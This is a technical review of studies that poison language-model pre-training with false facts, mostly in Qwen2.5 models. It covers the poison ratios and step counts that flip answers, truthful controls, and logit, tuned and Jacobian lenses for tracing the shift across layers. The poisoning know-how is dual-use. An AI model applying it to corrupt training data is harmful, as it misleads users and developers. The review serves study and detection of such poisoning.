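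Summing log-probabilities favors shorter answers because each extra token can only lower an answer's probability, although Churina and colleagues say the sum makes answers of different lengths comparable. In Krestnikov's experiments, the incorrect solutions from one consistent rule were about half a token shorter on average. This lowered the correct solution's share in his smallest models to 43.5%, compared with 46.7% on problems where all solutions had the same length. Tian and Rizoiu instead average the log-probability per token in their direct tests, but this can favor a less probable answer if one of its tokens is easy to predict. In the example above, "Marseille" is less probable than "Paris" but scores higher, with an average of −0.86 compared with −0.92, because its second token is so predictable. For a given pair of answers, the lengths stay the same throughout training, so changes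 in $\Delta LL$ are easier to trust than the exact point at which it crosses zero.

The layer-by-layer measurements in the same work use only the first token, which is simpler. Churina and colleagues report that this agrees with the full sum for their few multi-token answers. But it can't distinguish two answers that begin with the same token. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, 79 and 78 both start with "7", so their first-token difference is always zero.

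Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 500 false statements for each of several capitals and compared it with a truthfully trained version. For the capitals the poisoned model still got right, the true answer's average lead fell from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token. For those it got wrong, the lead fell from 16.4 to −0.30. The lead fell by almost the same amount in both groups, but an accuracy score would only reflect the damage in the second.

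A preference between two given answers doesn't always predict what the model writes. In the tests with 12 capitals, Llama asserted a false capital 17 times across the two prompts, and in ten of these cases the true capital had the higher score. None of the three models tested this way asserted the true capital when the false one had the higher score. So it helps to record both the preference and the written answer, as Churina and colleagues do.

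### How much false text, and for how long

Churina and colleagues continued the pre-training of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using only statements about the tested facts. They trained separate versions with poison ratios of 10%, 50%, 90% and 100%. The poison ratio is the share of these statements that were false; the rest were true.

This percentage isn't comparable with the 0.1% in the work of Zhang and colleagues, which was a share of all the text their models were trained on. Their models received more poison in absolute terms, since 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, whereas a whole training run in *Layer of Truth* uses about 12 million tokens.

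That run made one pass through the data in about 12,000 steps. Each step used four sequences of up to 256 tokens, or at most 1,024 tokens. The learning rate, which scales the size of each weight adjustment, peaked at 0.0001, 20 to 33 times the rate Tian and Rizoiu used for their two smallest Qwen2.5 models. Both the high rate and the narrow text could damage abilities unrelated to the planted facts.

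The researchers saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model at a given step, after every tenth of the training. They saved others at steps such as 100, 200 and 300, and around the point where the model first changed to a false answer. The checkpoints let researchers ask the model the same question before, during and after the change.

### What the poisoned models answered

In all four models, false answers became more common as the poison ratio rose. At 10%, the models gave the planted answer to 5–9% of questions, and at 50% they gave it to 27–33%. At 90% and 100%, the rate was above 55% for every model size and peaked at about 64% in the largest model. The abstract says that poisoning at 50–100% flips over 55% of responses, but the rate at 50% was only about half that.

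A further 25–35% of answers matched neither the true nor the planted answer, and this share changed little with the ratio. Churina and colleagues conclude that the false answers systematically replaced true ones and didn't just make the models less certain. But this share is a poor measure of uncertainty. It includes every reply that misses the point, such as "Time to celebrate", which one poisoned model wrote when asked for structured data. It can also miss real uncertainty, because a model that put 51% of its probability on Marseille and 49% on Paris could count as fully poisoned.

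Tian and Rizoiu got a higher rate from a similar mixture. They also trained their poisoned models on 465 true statements about each targeted capital, so 500 false ones made up 52% of the statements about it. At this dose, the 0.5B and 1.5B models ranked the false capital above the true one for 54.5% of the targets. At 1,000 false statements, or 68%, they did so for all of them. Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the scoring, because a direct comparison of two answers excludes any other reply. The studies also trained their models differently, so their figures can't give a common threshold.

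Churina and colleagues report that the model's preferences stayed stable for long stretches and then switched abruptly to the false answer. Under full poisoning, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. They equate this with about 100,000 tokens, but at their stated 1,024 tokens per step it would be about a million. Padding in short texts can't explain the difference, because the lower figure would mean about 25 tokens per text, and even the shortest of their published sample texts has 27 words. If each sequence held one text, 1,000 steps would include only about 77 false texts for each of the 52 facts.

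They interpret the sudden switches as false associations that stay latent until exposure reaches a threshold. The evidence for this is thin, because the recorded answer would also switch suddenly when a gradually declining $\Delta LL$ passed zero. Regular checkpoints were also almost 1,200 steps apart, so a change spread over several hundred steps could look like a jump. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) takes a more informative approach to ordinary fact learning, treating recall as a function of how often a model has encountered a fact rather than looking for a single moment of learning. Plotting $\Delta LL$ against the number of false texts seen would show whether poisoning has a threshold.

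### The truthful control

Training a model for thousands of steps on nothing but true text still changes it, so a control has to go through the same training as the poisoned model, with true answers in place of the false ones. Churina and colleagues trained one such control, a 3B model, with the same schedule and settings on what they call non-poisoned data. They used it to check performance on four general benchmarks, including HellaSwag, which tests common sense by having the model pick the most plausible continuation of a short text.

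The original 3B model scored 0.529 on HellaSwag. Subtracting the scores after training gives these losses:

| Training text | Average loss | Range across checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 10% false | 0.150 | 0.145–0.166 |
| 50% false | 0.162 | 0.150–0.176 |
| 90% false | 0.133 | 0.009–0.174 |
| 100% false | 0.121 | 0.015–0.167 |
| Not poisoned | not given | 0.01–0.17 |

The model without poison lost between 0.01 and 0.09 at early and middle checkpoints, and 0.15 to 0.17 at later ones. The poisoned models lost about as much, although Churina and colleagues call the first decline modest and attribute the "pronounced" decline of the poisoned models to poisoning. The average loss is smaller at 100% poison than at 10%, probably because the averages at the higher ratios include very early checkpoints, when the model had hardly changed. For the 3B model, these figures are not good evidence that the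 false content caused the loss of common sense.

The 7B models lost more on HellaSwag, between 0.21 and 0.27 on average, but there was no 7B control to compare them with. On a test of formal logic, the poisoned 7B models improved from 0.472 to between 0.73 and 0.81. The lack of a 7B control also undermines Churina and colleagues' conclusion that poisoning caused this improvement. They point out that their control didn't improve, but it was a 3B model, and the poisoned 3B models didn't improve either.

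Tian and Rizoiu built closer controls. In their main experiments on capitals, the training text for the small Qwen2.5 models starts with 465 true statements about each of 43 countries' capitals. They then add statements about 11 of these countries, false in one version and true in the other, using the same sentence templates in the same positions. Both models start from the same weights and use the same training schedule and random seed. The texts match row by row, although their token counts can differ slightly because some city names take more tokens than others.

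A second truthful model is trained on the same text as the control, but with a different random seed. The differences between these two models give a rough estimate of how much variation to expect from chance alone.

For a broader check, Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on text that gave the capital of Spain as either Madrid or Beijing. They then tested the models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. If $A_0$, $A_C$ and $A_P$ are the accuracies of the original, truthfully trained and poisoned models, the total change splits into two parts:

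$$A_P - A_0 = (A_C - A_0) + (A_P - A_C)$$

The original model scored 77.35%, the truthful one 73.28% and the poisoned one 72.97%. Most of the poisoned model's 4.39-point drop from the original also appears in the truthful model, which dropped 4.07 points. The 0.31-point difference between the poisoned and truthful models is within the range of chance, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.86 points to a gain of 0.24.

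They repeated the test with text that placed the spleen on either the left (correct) or the right side of the body. The poisoned model lost 8.01 points, but it scored only 0.21 points below the truthful control. The poisoning had worked, since the model favoured the false answer on all 12 questions about the spleen's position. Yet the model still answered both MMLU questions about the spleen's location correctly. A general benchmark can therefore show a large loss that has little to do with the poison and still fail to detect the changed fact.

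A truthful control can also reveal harm that a comparison with the original model misses. When Tian and Rizoiu put five worked examples before each MMLU question, the poisoned model that had learned about Beijing scored 72.08%. That was almost identical to the original model's 72.07% but 1.16 points below the truthful model's 73.24%. They ran this analysis only after seeing the results without examples, so it needs independent replication.

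One control run may not be enough. In three pairs of training runs about the capital of Spain, the poisoned model was 0.31 and 0.35 points behind its truthful control in the first two pairs, but 10.45 points ahead in the third. The truthful model in that pair had dropped to 61% for reasons unrelated to false content. Truthful training can even do more damage than false training. In another test, Llama had to answer 768 questions with just "A" or "B". The poisoned model gave 648 invalid replies. The truthful model's replies were all invalid, and each repeated a passage from its training text.

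The same problem affects comparisons of layers. Churina and colleagues measure how far the layers have moved by comparing early and late checkpoints from the same poisoned run. The difference includes the effects of both the false answers and more than 10,000 extra training steps on a narrow collection of short texts. A truthful model saved at the same late step would help separate the two effects.

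## Reading the preferred answer at each layer

A transformer scores "Paris" and "Marseille" only after its last layer. But the vector at the final position has the same number of dimensions after every layer, so researchers can apply the output step early and see which answer scores higher at that layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique, called the logit lens, in 2020. Newer lenses transform the vector before scoring it, and they sometimes give a different result from the logit lens for the same layer of the same model.

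### The logit lens step by step

For the prompt "The capital of France is", the calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the model and save the vector at the final position, above "is", after each layer.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to the saved vector.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Subtract the score of "Marseille" from the score of "Paris".

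If $h^l$ is the saved vector after layer $l$, and $u_P$ and $u_M$ are the unembedding vectors for the two cities, the result is

$$D^l = (u_P - u_M) \cdot \text{norm}(h^l)$$

A positive $D^l$ means the readout at layer $l$ favours the true answer. After the last layer, $D^l$ must equal the model's actual logit difference, so comparing the two is a useful check on the code.

The final vector equals $h^l$ plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens amounts to setting those later additions to zero, as *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out. The model never computes these intermediate scores. A lead for "Paris" at layer 20 shows which answer the vector points toward, but not whether later layers use that information.

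It's tempting to skip the normalisation in step 2, but this can change the result a lot. Qwen2.5 and many other recent models use RMS normalisation, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned number, the gain. Take a toy model with two numbers per vector, a saved vector of (3, 4), answer directions (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Marseille", and a gain of 1 for both entries. Without normalisation the difference is 3 − 4 = −1. The root mean square is

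$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2 + 4^2}{2}} \approx 3.54$$

so the normalised vector is about (0.85, 1.13) and the difference is about −0.28. "Marseille" is then 1.3 times as probable as "Paris", where the unnormalised figure would have made it 2.7 times as probable. The gain can even reverse the preference. With a gain of 2 for the first entry and 1 for the second, the same vector gives +0.57.

Normalisation also makes $D^l$ sensitive to information unrelated to either city. Suppose the toy vector has a third entry that neither answer uses. The difference is −0.35 for (3, 4, 0) but only −0.13 for (3, 4, 12). The preference seems to have weakened by more than half, although the two entries that determine it are the same. If the lead of "Paris" shrinks in the late layers of a poisoned model, those layers may have added something against "Paris", or they may have added a lot of unrelated material. Plotting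 the size of the vector next to $D^l$ helps distinguish these cases.

### Ranks and first tokens

The difference $D^l$ compares the scores of only two tokens. Suppose that at layer 10 "Paris" has the 5,000th-highest score in the vocabulary and "Marseille" the 9,000th. $D^l$ is positive, but this hardly shows that the model has retrieved the capital of France. So researchers often also record the true answer's rank, which is one plus the number of tokens with a higher score. They may count an answer as visible once it reaches, say, the top ten.

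Unlike $D^l$, rank depends on the scores of unrelated words. "Paris" could drop out of the top ten because a dozen of them overtook it, even if its lead over "Marseille" stayed the same. But the rescaling that distorts $D^l$ doesn't affect rank, because dividing all scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

Some tokens rank high for almost any prompt, so a token's rank needs to be compared with that of a control. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines whether language-model agents that give in to a majority still represent their original premise. It measures how often the first token of a relevant name enters the top 100 and subtracts the rate for a control name. For France, the control could be another well-known city that the poisoned texts never mention.

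Both measures usually score only the first token of an answer, so neither can distinguish 78 from 79 at any layer if both start with the token "7". One remedy is to move the shared token into the prompt ("The atomic number of gold is 7") and compare the tokens that follow. The prompt then contains part of the answer, so the curve no longer describes the original question. Several words can also begin with the same token. If a tokenizer splits "Marseille" into "Mar" and "seille", a high score for "Mar" might have come from "March".

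### Which layers and heads moved the difference

The logit lens shows the running total after each layer. To find out what produced that total, researchers can hold the scale of the final normalisation fixed and split the final difference into separate contributions. Let $c$ stand for the starting embedding or the output of one attention or MLP block, $g$ for the gain and $s$ for the root mean square of the whole final vector. Then

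$$D = \frac{1}{s} \sum_c (u_P - u_M) \cdot (g \odot c)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each term is the direct contribution of one part to the final difference.

If the toy vector (3, 4) was (3, 1) before the last layer added (0, 3), everything before the last layer contributes (3 − 1)/3.54, or about +0.57, and the last layer contributes −3/3.54, or about −0.85. The sum is −0.28, as before. This illustrates how a model can favor "Paris" until the last layer and then prefer another answer.

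The logit lens gives a different figure for the same event. Before the last layer, the root mean square of (3, 1) was 2.24, so the lens would have shown +0.89. The curve falls by about 1.18 in the last layer, but the layer's own push towards "Marseille" accounts for 0.85 of this. The other 0.33 comes from the growth of the vector, which shrinks the earlier contribution. The slope of a lens curve combines these two effects, so it doesn't isolate the work of each layer.

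An attention block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the same formula gives each head's contribution. Each head's output is itself a weighted sum over token positions, so researchers can also calculate how much of a head's contribution towards "Marseille" came from the position of "France" and how much from the rest of the prompt.

These figures cover only direct contributions. An early MLP block at the "France" position may help produce "Paris", but it adds nothing to the vector above "is", so its effect is counted under the head that later moves the information across. A head with a large contribution may also be replaceable, as in the experiments by Hochman and colleagues where different sets of layers led to the same answer.

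### The tuned lens

The logit lens decodes every layer as if it represented information the same way the final layer does. Belrose and colleagues found that this assumption often fails. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top token was often just the last token the model had read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically gave some words too much probability and others too little. Averaged over many texts, its predictions differed from the model's actual predictions by around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one 75 times as large as the other, differed by 0.0068 bits on this measure.

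This kind of bias is a serious problem when comparing two answers. If the lens ranks "Paris" above "Marseille" at layer 10 regardless of the prompt, a positive $D^{10}$ after "The capital of France is" is not evidence that the model has retrieved France's capital.

Belrose and colleagues proposed two reasons for the bias. Later layers may add roughly the same vector on every prompt, in which case setting their output to zero removes something the output step needs. And the directions that carry information drift from layer to layer, so a direction that stands for "Paris" at the end may stand for something else in the middle. Their tuned lens corrects for both by adding a vector $b_l$ and multiplying by a matrix $A_l$ at each layer:

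$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h^l) = W_U \, \text{norm}(A_l h^l + b_l)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The researchers leave the model's weights alone and train only $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. The lens starts out identical to the logit lens and needs about 250 training steps on ordinary text, with no labels saying which statements are true.

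This removed most of the bias. The researchers also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. At layer 18 of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, they erased one direction at a time from the residual stream. Directions that mattered more to the lens tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

In one experiment, researchers gave three models prompts containing wrongly labelled examples and used the tuned lens to read a label from each layer. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the output, which resembles the loss of a true answer. However, the false information was in the prompt, not the training data, so the weights hadn't changed.

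The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final answer as early as possible, and a poisoned model's final answer is "Marseille". If the middle layers contain signs of both cities, a lens fitted to this model could output "Marseille" at the first hint that the question is about France's capital, and never output "Paris". The model would then appear never to have retrieved "Paris", even if it had retrieved it and later lost it.

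Using the original model's lens on the poisoned model avoids training a lens on poisoned outputs. Belrose and colleagues found that such transfers work well on average. On Vicuna 13B, a chatbot version of LLaMA 13B, a lens trained on LLaMA was almost as good as one trained on Vicuna itself. At worst, the divergence rose by 0.3 bits per byte of text. But the average loss over general text could be small even if the error on 52 poisoned facts is large.

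*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies whether open models can explain closed ones, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses and found no sign that changing the lens made much difference. The paper calls this check exploratory, and it used a single random seed.

### The Jacobian lens

A newer method asks what a vector tends to make the model say, now or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in an output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. Here the input is the vector after layer $l$ at some position $t$, and the output is the final vector at the same or a later position $t'$. The researchers average this table over positions and over 1,000 texts:

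$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial h^l_t}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

They then score $J_l h^l$ with the usual normalisation and unembedding. Replacing $J_l$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly with prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. In one prompt, the model has to work out "Mars" to answer "red". Through successive layers, the J-lens showed a word for colour, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only meaningless fragments below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. On six sets of such prompts, the J-lens recovered the intermediate step most often and the tuned lens least often. This supports the worry that a tuned lens could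 skip over a retrieved "Paris".

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives another example, in which a model wrote about a kick while avoiding the word "ball". At a middle layer, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens gave only punctuation fragments at about 0.001. This is a single example, chosen because it was typical of that model.

The J-lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues see this as a strength, because a lens that predicts the output may hide the steps leading to it. But $D^l$ is meant to measure the model's preference for the next token. The J-lens averages over effects on all later tokens, so it could rank "Paris" above "Marseille" because the model is likely to mention Paris in the next few sentences, even if its immediate answer is "Marseille".

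In an informal replication on GPT-2, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher at all 11 layers tested in the small GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, which is consistent with the weakness Gurnee and colleagues found. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, the task it should suit best, and that result is harder to explain away. However, the replication used very small, old models and far fewer texts to fit the lens (30, then 150), and it didn't test for unspoken intermediate steps. The J-lens may only work well in larger models, so whether it works in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 would need checking.

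Short factual prompts are also a problem for the J-lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that the lens's reference code skips the first 16 positions of each text when it computes the average, because vectors there have unusual statistics. "The capital of France is" has about five tokens, so all of its positions fall in the skipped range. Putting enough neutral text before the question would move it into the range on which the lens was fitted.

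Petrowitsch and colleagues also describe a refinement called the J++-lens. It sorts positions into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and weights the clusters so that the lens recovers known intermediate steps. The fit uses questions the model answers correctly. Anyone fitting the lens to a poisoned model should exclude the poisoned facts from those questions, or the lens will partly depend on the outcome it is meant to measure.

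*U-Space* (2026) notes that an average Jacobian is specific to one checkpoint. *Silent Dissent* refitted its lens for this reason, after finding that the published one for Gemma came from the base model rather than the instruction-tuned version it was studying. Fitting separate lenses to the original and poisoned models may create a difference between their curves that isn't in the vectors, but a shared lens may suit one model better than the other. A result is more convincing if it holds both with separate lenses and with a shared one.

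Otherwise the J-lens has many of the same limits as the older lenses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that it is most informative between roughly 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that it still works mainly with single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues saw "blackmail" only as the fragments "black" and "ext". They have developed a variant for longer words, but it tends to show the answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

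### Information that two scores leave out

Every lens reduces a vector of thousands of numbers to a list of token scores, and $D^l$ reduces that list to one number, so much of what the vector contains has no effect on $D^l$. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much information survives such reductions in models that answer questions about images. They asked the models whether a picture contained an object, such as a blue sphere, and requested a one-word reply. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict details they hadn't asked about, such as the sphere's material.

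The probes recovered almost every detail from the residual stream with near-perfect accuracy, except the object's exact position. Tuned-lens scores for only "yes" and "no" across all layers still contained much of this information. The final scores for those two words mostly reflected things that could change the answer, such as noise in the picture. But the probes could again predict the sphere's material and size when the researchers gave them more of the final scores.

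By analogy, a poisoned model with a final difference of −3 could still carry information about Paris right up to the output, but the two scores that decide the answer would be a poor way to detect it. The analogy is imperfect because the details of the sphere came from the picture, whereas a model must retrieve a capital from its weights. Fedzechkina and colleagues also stress that a probe shows that information is available, not that the model uses it.

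A lens can also be used to search for words other than the two answers. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used the J-lens to search for "false", "wrong", "incorrect" and similar words in the middle layers of a model that had a false claim in its prompt. It found no evidence that the model internally treated the claim as false. The same search would be easy to run on a poisoned model, but a negative result would be weak evidence that the model has no record of the truth, because the model could represent a conflict between two capitals without any of those words.

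### Layer 0 contains only the last token

Lens curves often start at layer 0, which usually means the vectors before any layer has run. The vector above "is" is then the embedding of "is", plus information about its position in models that add this at the start. Attention hasn't yet moved anything from "France", so the lens would give the same result for "The capital of Japan is" or "The fastest animal on land is".

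A preference at layer 0 for "cheetah" over "tiger", or for "Paris" over "Marseille", therefore depends on how the embedding of the last token lines up with the unembedding vectors of the two answers, and can't reflect knowledge of the question. If all the prompts end in the same token, the layer-0 value for a given pair of answers is the same for every prompt.

This constant can change during poisoning. Training on thousands of sentences that contain "Marseille" may alter the unembedding vector for that word, or the embedding of "is", and so shift $D^0$. A graph would then show the poisoned model favouring the false answer from layer 0, as though the damage began in the earliest layers. One control is to score the same two cities after an unrelated prompt that ends in the same token. The readings for the two prompts should match at layer 0, and only a difference between them in later layers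 can be specific to France.

Some programs use 0 for the output of the first layer instead. Attention has already run once by then, so the vector may contain a little information from the rest of the prompt. It helps to know which convention a graph follows before interpreting its left edge.

The limit also applies to the tuned lens, which can only transform the vector it receives. If that vector is the same for every question, the lens's output is too. Further up, in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the added vector $b_l$. That vector doesn't depend on the prompt, so the lens was mostly predicting words that are common in any text.

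### Some models show the answer much later than others

How early an answer becomes visible depends heavily on the model. *MechLens* (Gao, 2026) measured this with 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. For each question, Gao used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the correct answer's first token ranked in the top ten. The table gives the share of answers whose first token didn't reach the top ten before the last layer.

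| Model | Layers | Not in the top ten before the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 93.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 27.1% |

The abstract gives 26.8% for Mistral. Gao calls the pattern "late crystallization" and concludes that facts stay implicit in the residual stream until they appear abruptly in the final layers.

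The figures don't support the second half of that claim. If an answer never enters the top ten at an intermediate layer, the formula assigns it to the last layer, even if it isn't in the top ten there either. The 85.9% for Qwen2.5-7B therefore combines answers that first entered the top ten at the last layer with answers that never entered it. Gao included every question, whether or not the model knew the answer, and in a multiple-choice test on the same benchmark the model preferred the correct option only 22% of the time. TruthfulQA's correct answers are also often whole sentences, so their first token may be a word like "The" or "You", which reveals little about the fact.

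Gao argues that a tuned lens rules out an artefact of the logit lens. On Qwen2.5-7B, the only model tested this way, the tuned lens put the share of late answers at 85.7%, almost the same as the logit lens's 85.9%. But the two lenses gave the same layer for only 74.9% of the questions, so both can have placed the answer late on at most 74.9%. At least 11.0% of answers were therefore late under the logit lens but intermediate under the tuned lens. That is at least three-quarters of the 14.3% that the tuned lens found at an intermediate layer.

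Two unrelated lenses with these rates would both class 73.6% of the answers as late by chance, so the observed agreement is barely better than chance. The lenses also disagreed about depth. Based on the reported averages, answers that became visible before the last layer first appeared around layer 23 with the logit lens and around layer 8 with the tuned lens, which may have been predicting common first words at that layer. The control shows that both lenses miss most of the answers, but it doesn't show that they identify the same facts as late-emerging.

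Gao also found that removing the final normalisation didn't change how the answers were distributed across the layers. If this removed only the rescaling, the result was guaranteed, because rescaling doesn't affect ranks. A comparison with sentiment classification is more interesting, since only 0.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were late on that task. But sentiment has just a few possible answers, which makes the top ten easier to reach, and 49.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were still late.

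The contrast between model families is better supported. Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B had similar multiple-choice scores (20%, 19% and 22%), so differences in knowledge can't easily explain why so many more answers were visible early in Mistral. Agarwal's transplants, which don't rely on a lens, also showed the subject taking effect much later in Qwen2.5-3B than in Llama-3-8B. Gao suggests that Mistral's sliding-window attention, which limits how far back a position can attend, may be responsible, but acknowledges that no experiment has tested this.

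Gao also looked for individual attention heads responsible for the late appearance by setting the output of one head at a time to zero at the layer assigned to each answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most influential tenth of the heads accounted for 7.3% of the total effect on rank, close to the 7.1% expected if every head mattered equally. This test may have missed the extraction heads that Geva and colleagues found, because the assigned layer was the last one for most questions, and those heads may extract the answer several layers earlier.

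For Qwen2.5, a missing "Paris" in the middle layers of a poisoned model is weak evidence of damage, because the unpoisoned model may not show it there either. Further training can also change how early the answer becomes visible. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the share of late answers was 37.3%, compared with 85.9% without instruction tuning, even though the tuning was not meant to move facts. If ordinary further training can change a lens reading this much, a shift in a poisoned model's curve means little without a truthful control.

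## How the preference at each layer changed in poisoned models

In poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, the preference for the true answer drops mainly in the last dozen of the model's 36 layers. This is the main result of the logit-lens experiment in *Layer of Truth*. Churina and colleagues tested three checkpoints at each of four poison ratios, using the same 52 questions. They calculated the first-token logit difference after each layer for every question, then averaged it across questions. Layer 0 is the embedding, and layer 36 is the end of the model.

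It's unclear whether Churina and colleagues applied the final normalisation. They call it optional, and their equation treats the normalised and unnormalised scores as equal, which they aren't. Without normalisation, any preference grows when the vector grows, so vector growth could account for some of a steep drop in the late layers. But growth alone can't make a positive score difference negative, so it can't explain a reversal of preference.

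### The final layer at four poison ratios

The table gives the average difference at layer 36, with each checkpoint's training step in brackets. For the 10% ratio, the published range covers layers 30 to 36 and all three checkpoints.

| Poison ratio | Early checkpoint | Intermediate checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.51 (100) | −4.78 (1,161) | −7.3 (11,610) |
| 90% | no figure | no figure (3,540) | −4.5 (11,800) |
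| 50% | no figure (1,165) | about −0.6 (5,825) | −1.5 (11,650) |
| 10% | +3 to +4 (1,131) | +3 to +4 (5,655) | +3 to +4 (11,310) |

These values are differences between logits, so at −7.3 the false token is about 1,500 times as probable as the true one, and at +3 the true token is about 20 times as probable as the false one.

The columns aren't directly comparable. Churina and colleagues describe the intermediate checkpoints as lying between steps 3,500 and 5,800, but the one for full poisoning comes from step 1,161, a tenth of the way through training and almost the same step as the "early" checkpoints at 50% and 10%. The final checkpoints are all at similar steps, so they give the fairest comparison between poisoning ratios.

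Churina and colleagues interpret the final values as a threshold followed by saturation, but neither part of this interpretation is secure. They think a ratio of 50% is too low to invert the model's preferences completely, and that going from 90% to 100% adds little.

The results can be explained without a sudden change at some critical dose. Suppose a model learned to give each answer as often as it appeared in the new text, and every fact had the same mix of true and false statements. The difference would then be log(0.9/0.1), or +2.2, at a ratio of 10%, 0 at 50%, and −2.2 at 90%, with no lower limit at 100%. The measured values at 10% and 90% are more extreme than this predicts, but the values come in the same order, and the one at 50% is fairly close to zero.

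The fully poisoned model is a bigger problem for the saturation claim. It reached −4.78 by step 1,161, slightly below where the 90% model ended after 11,800 steps, and then continued to −7.3. The 10% of statements that remained true in the 90% model's training data may therefore have made a considerable difference. With only one training run per ratio, it is hard to say how much of this difference would recur.

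At 10% poisoning, nine in ten training statements were still true, so the training may have strengthened the true answers. The positive values at 10% may therefore reflect this extra learning, although Churina and colleagues describe them as a sign of aggregate resistance to poisoning. They don't report a curve for the original model on the same questions, which would help separate the two explanations.

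### The layers under full poisoning

At step 100 of the fully poisoned run, the average difference was close to zero at almost every layer. It lay between −0.8 and −0.1 in layers 1 to 10, peaked at +0.54 at layer 20 and was +0.51 at the last layer.

By step 1,161, the average preference had changed in the later layers. It was still slightly positive at layer 24, but it fell from +0.2 at layer 25 to −0.25 at layer 27 and to −4.78 at layer 36. So about two-thirds of the eventual shift at the final layer happened in the first tenth of training.

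At step 11,610, the late drop was deeper, and the middle of the curve had also become slightly negative. Layers 13 to 27 averaged between −0.4 and −0.6. Churina and colleagues take this as a sign that the damage spread from the late layers to earlier ones as training continued.

This mild inversion is hard to trust because the results varied so much between questions. The standard deviation in the middle layers was about 3 to 6, which gives a standard error of 0.4 to 0.8 for the average over 52 questions. With a measured average of −0.4 or −0.6, the true average could easily be zero. The same applies to the peak of +0.54 at step 100. Comparing each question with itself at the two checkpoints might reveal a smaller but consistent shift, but this isn't possible with the published averages. The result at the final layer is much more reliable, since −7.3 is almost nine standard errors below zero.

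The late drop starts at about layer 25 under full poisoning. It also occurs at the other poisoning ratios, but starts at different depths. At step 3,540, the decline in the 90% model began around layer 30. At step 5,825, the average preference in the 50% model stayed near zero through layer 27 and then became slightly negative. Even at the end of training, layers 10 to 25 of the 50% model showed no general preference for the false answers.

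Churina and colleagues also report a swing of about 16 at the final layer under full poisoning, but their own averages give about 7.8 (0.51 − (−7.3)). The figure of 16 matches the change for one question they examined, about the fastest animal.

### Cheetah against tiger

The question was "Which animal runs the fastest?", with "cheetah" as the true answer and "tiger" as the planted one. The curves compare step 100 with step 11,610.

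| Layers | Step 100 | Step 11,610 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about +18 | about +18 |
| 1–3 | falls from +15 to +5 | nearly the same |
| 4–10 | +4, then rises to +10.5 | gradual decline |
| 11–24 | between +3 and +7 | levels off at +2 to +3 |
| 26 | still positive | begins a steep fall |
| 28 | still positive | crosses zero |
| 36 | +4.5 | −11.5 |

At the end of the model, the first token of "cheetah" is about 90 times as probable as that of "tiger" at step 100. By step 11,610, the first token of "tiger" is about 100,000 times as probable as that of "cheetah".

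Churina and colleagues define the divergence between two checkpoints as

$$\text{Divergence}_l = D^l_{\text{early}} - D^l_{\text{late}}$$

and give it as about +8 at layer 36. Their own values for that layer give 4.5 − (−11.5) = 16. Elsewhere in the same description they do mention a swing of about 16, so the 8 is probably an error.

Some of the gap arises before the last ten layers, contrary to what they suggest. The two curves begin to separate around layer 10, where the step-100 checkpoint peaks. In the layers up to 24, the early model's difference is between +3 and +7 and the poisoned model's is between +2 and +3, so the gap there could be as large as 5. At least 11 of the 16 points must still come from the last twelve layers, so the late drop is real on this measure.

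The +18 at layer 0 is not evidence of retrieval, because that vector contains only the last token of the prompt. The later layers are more informative, because the poisoned model still favors "cheetah" at layer 24 and loses that preference within a few layers.

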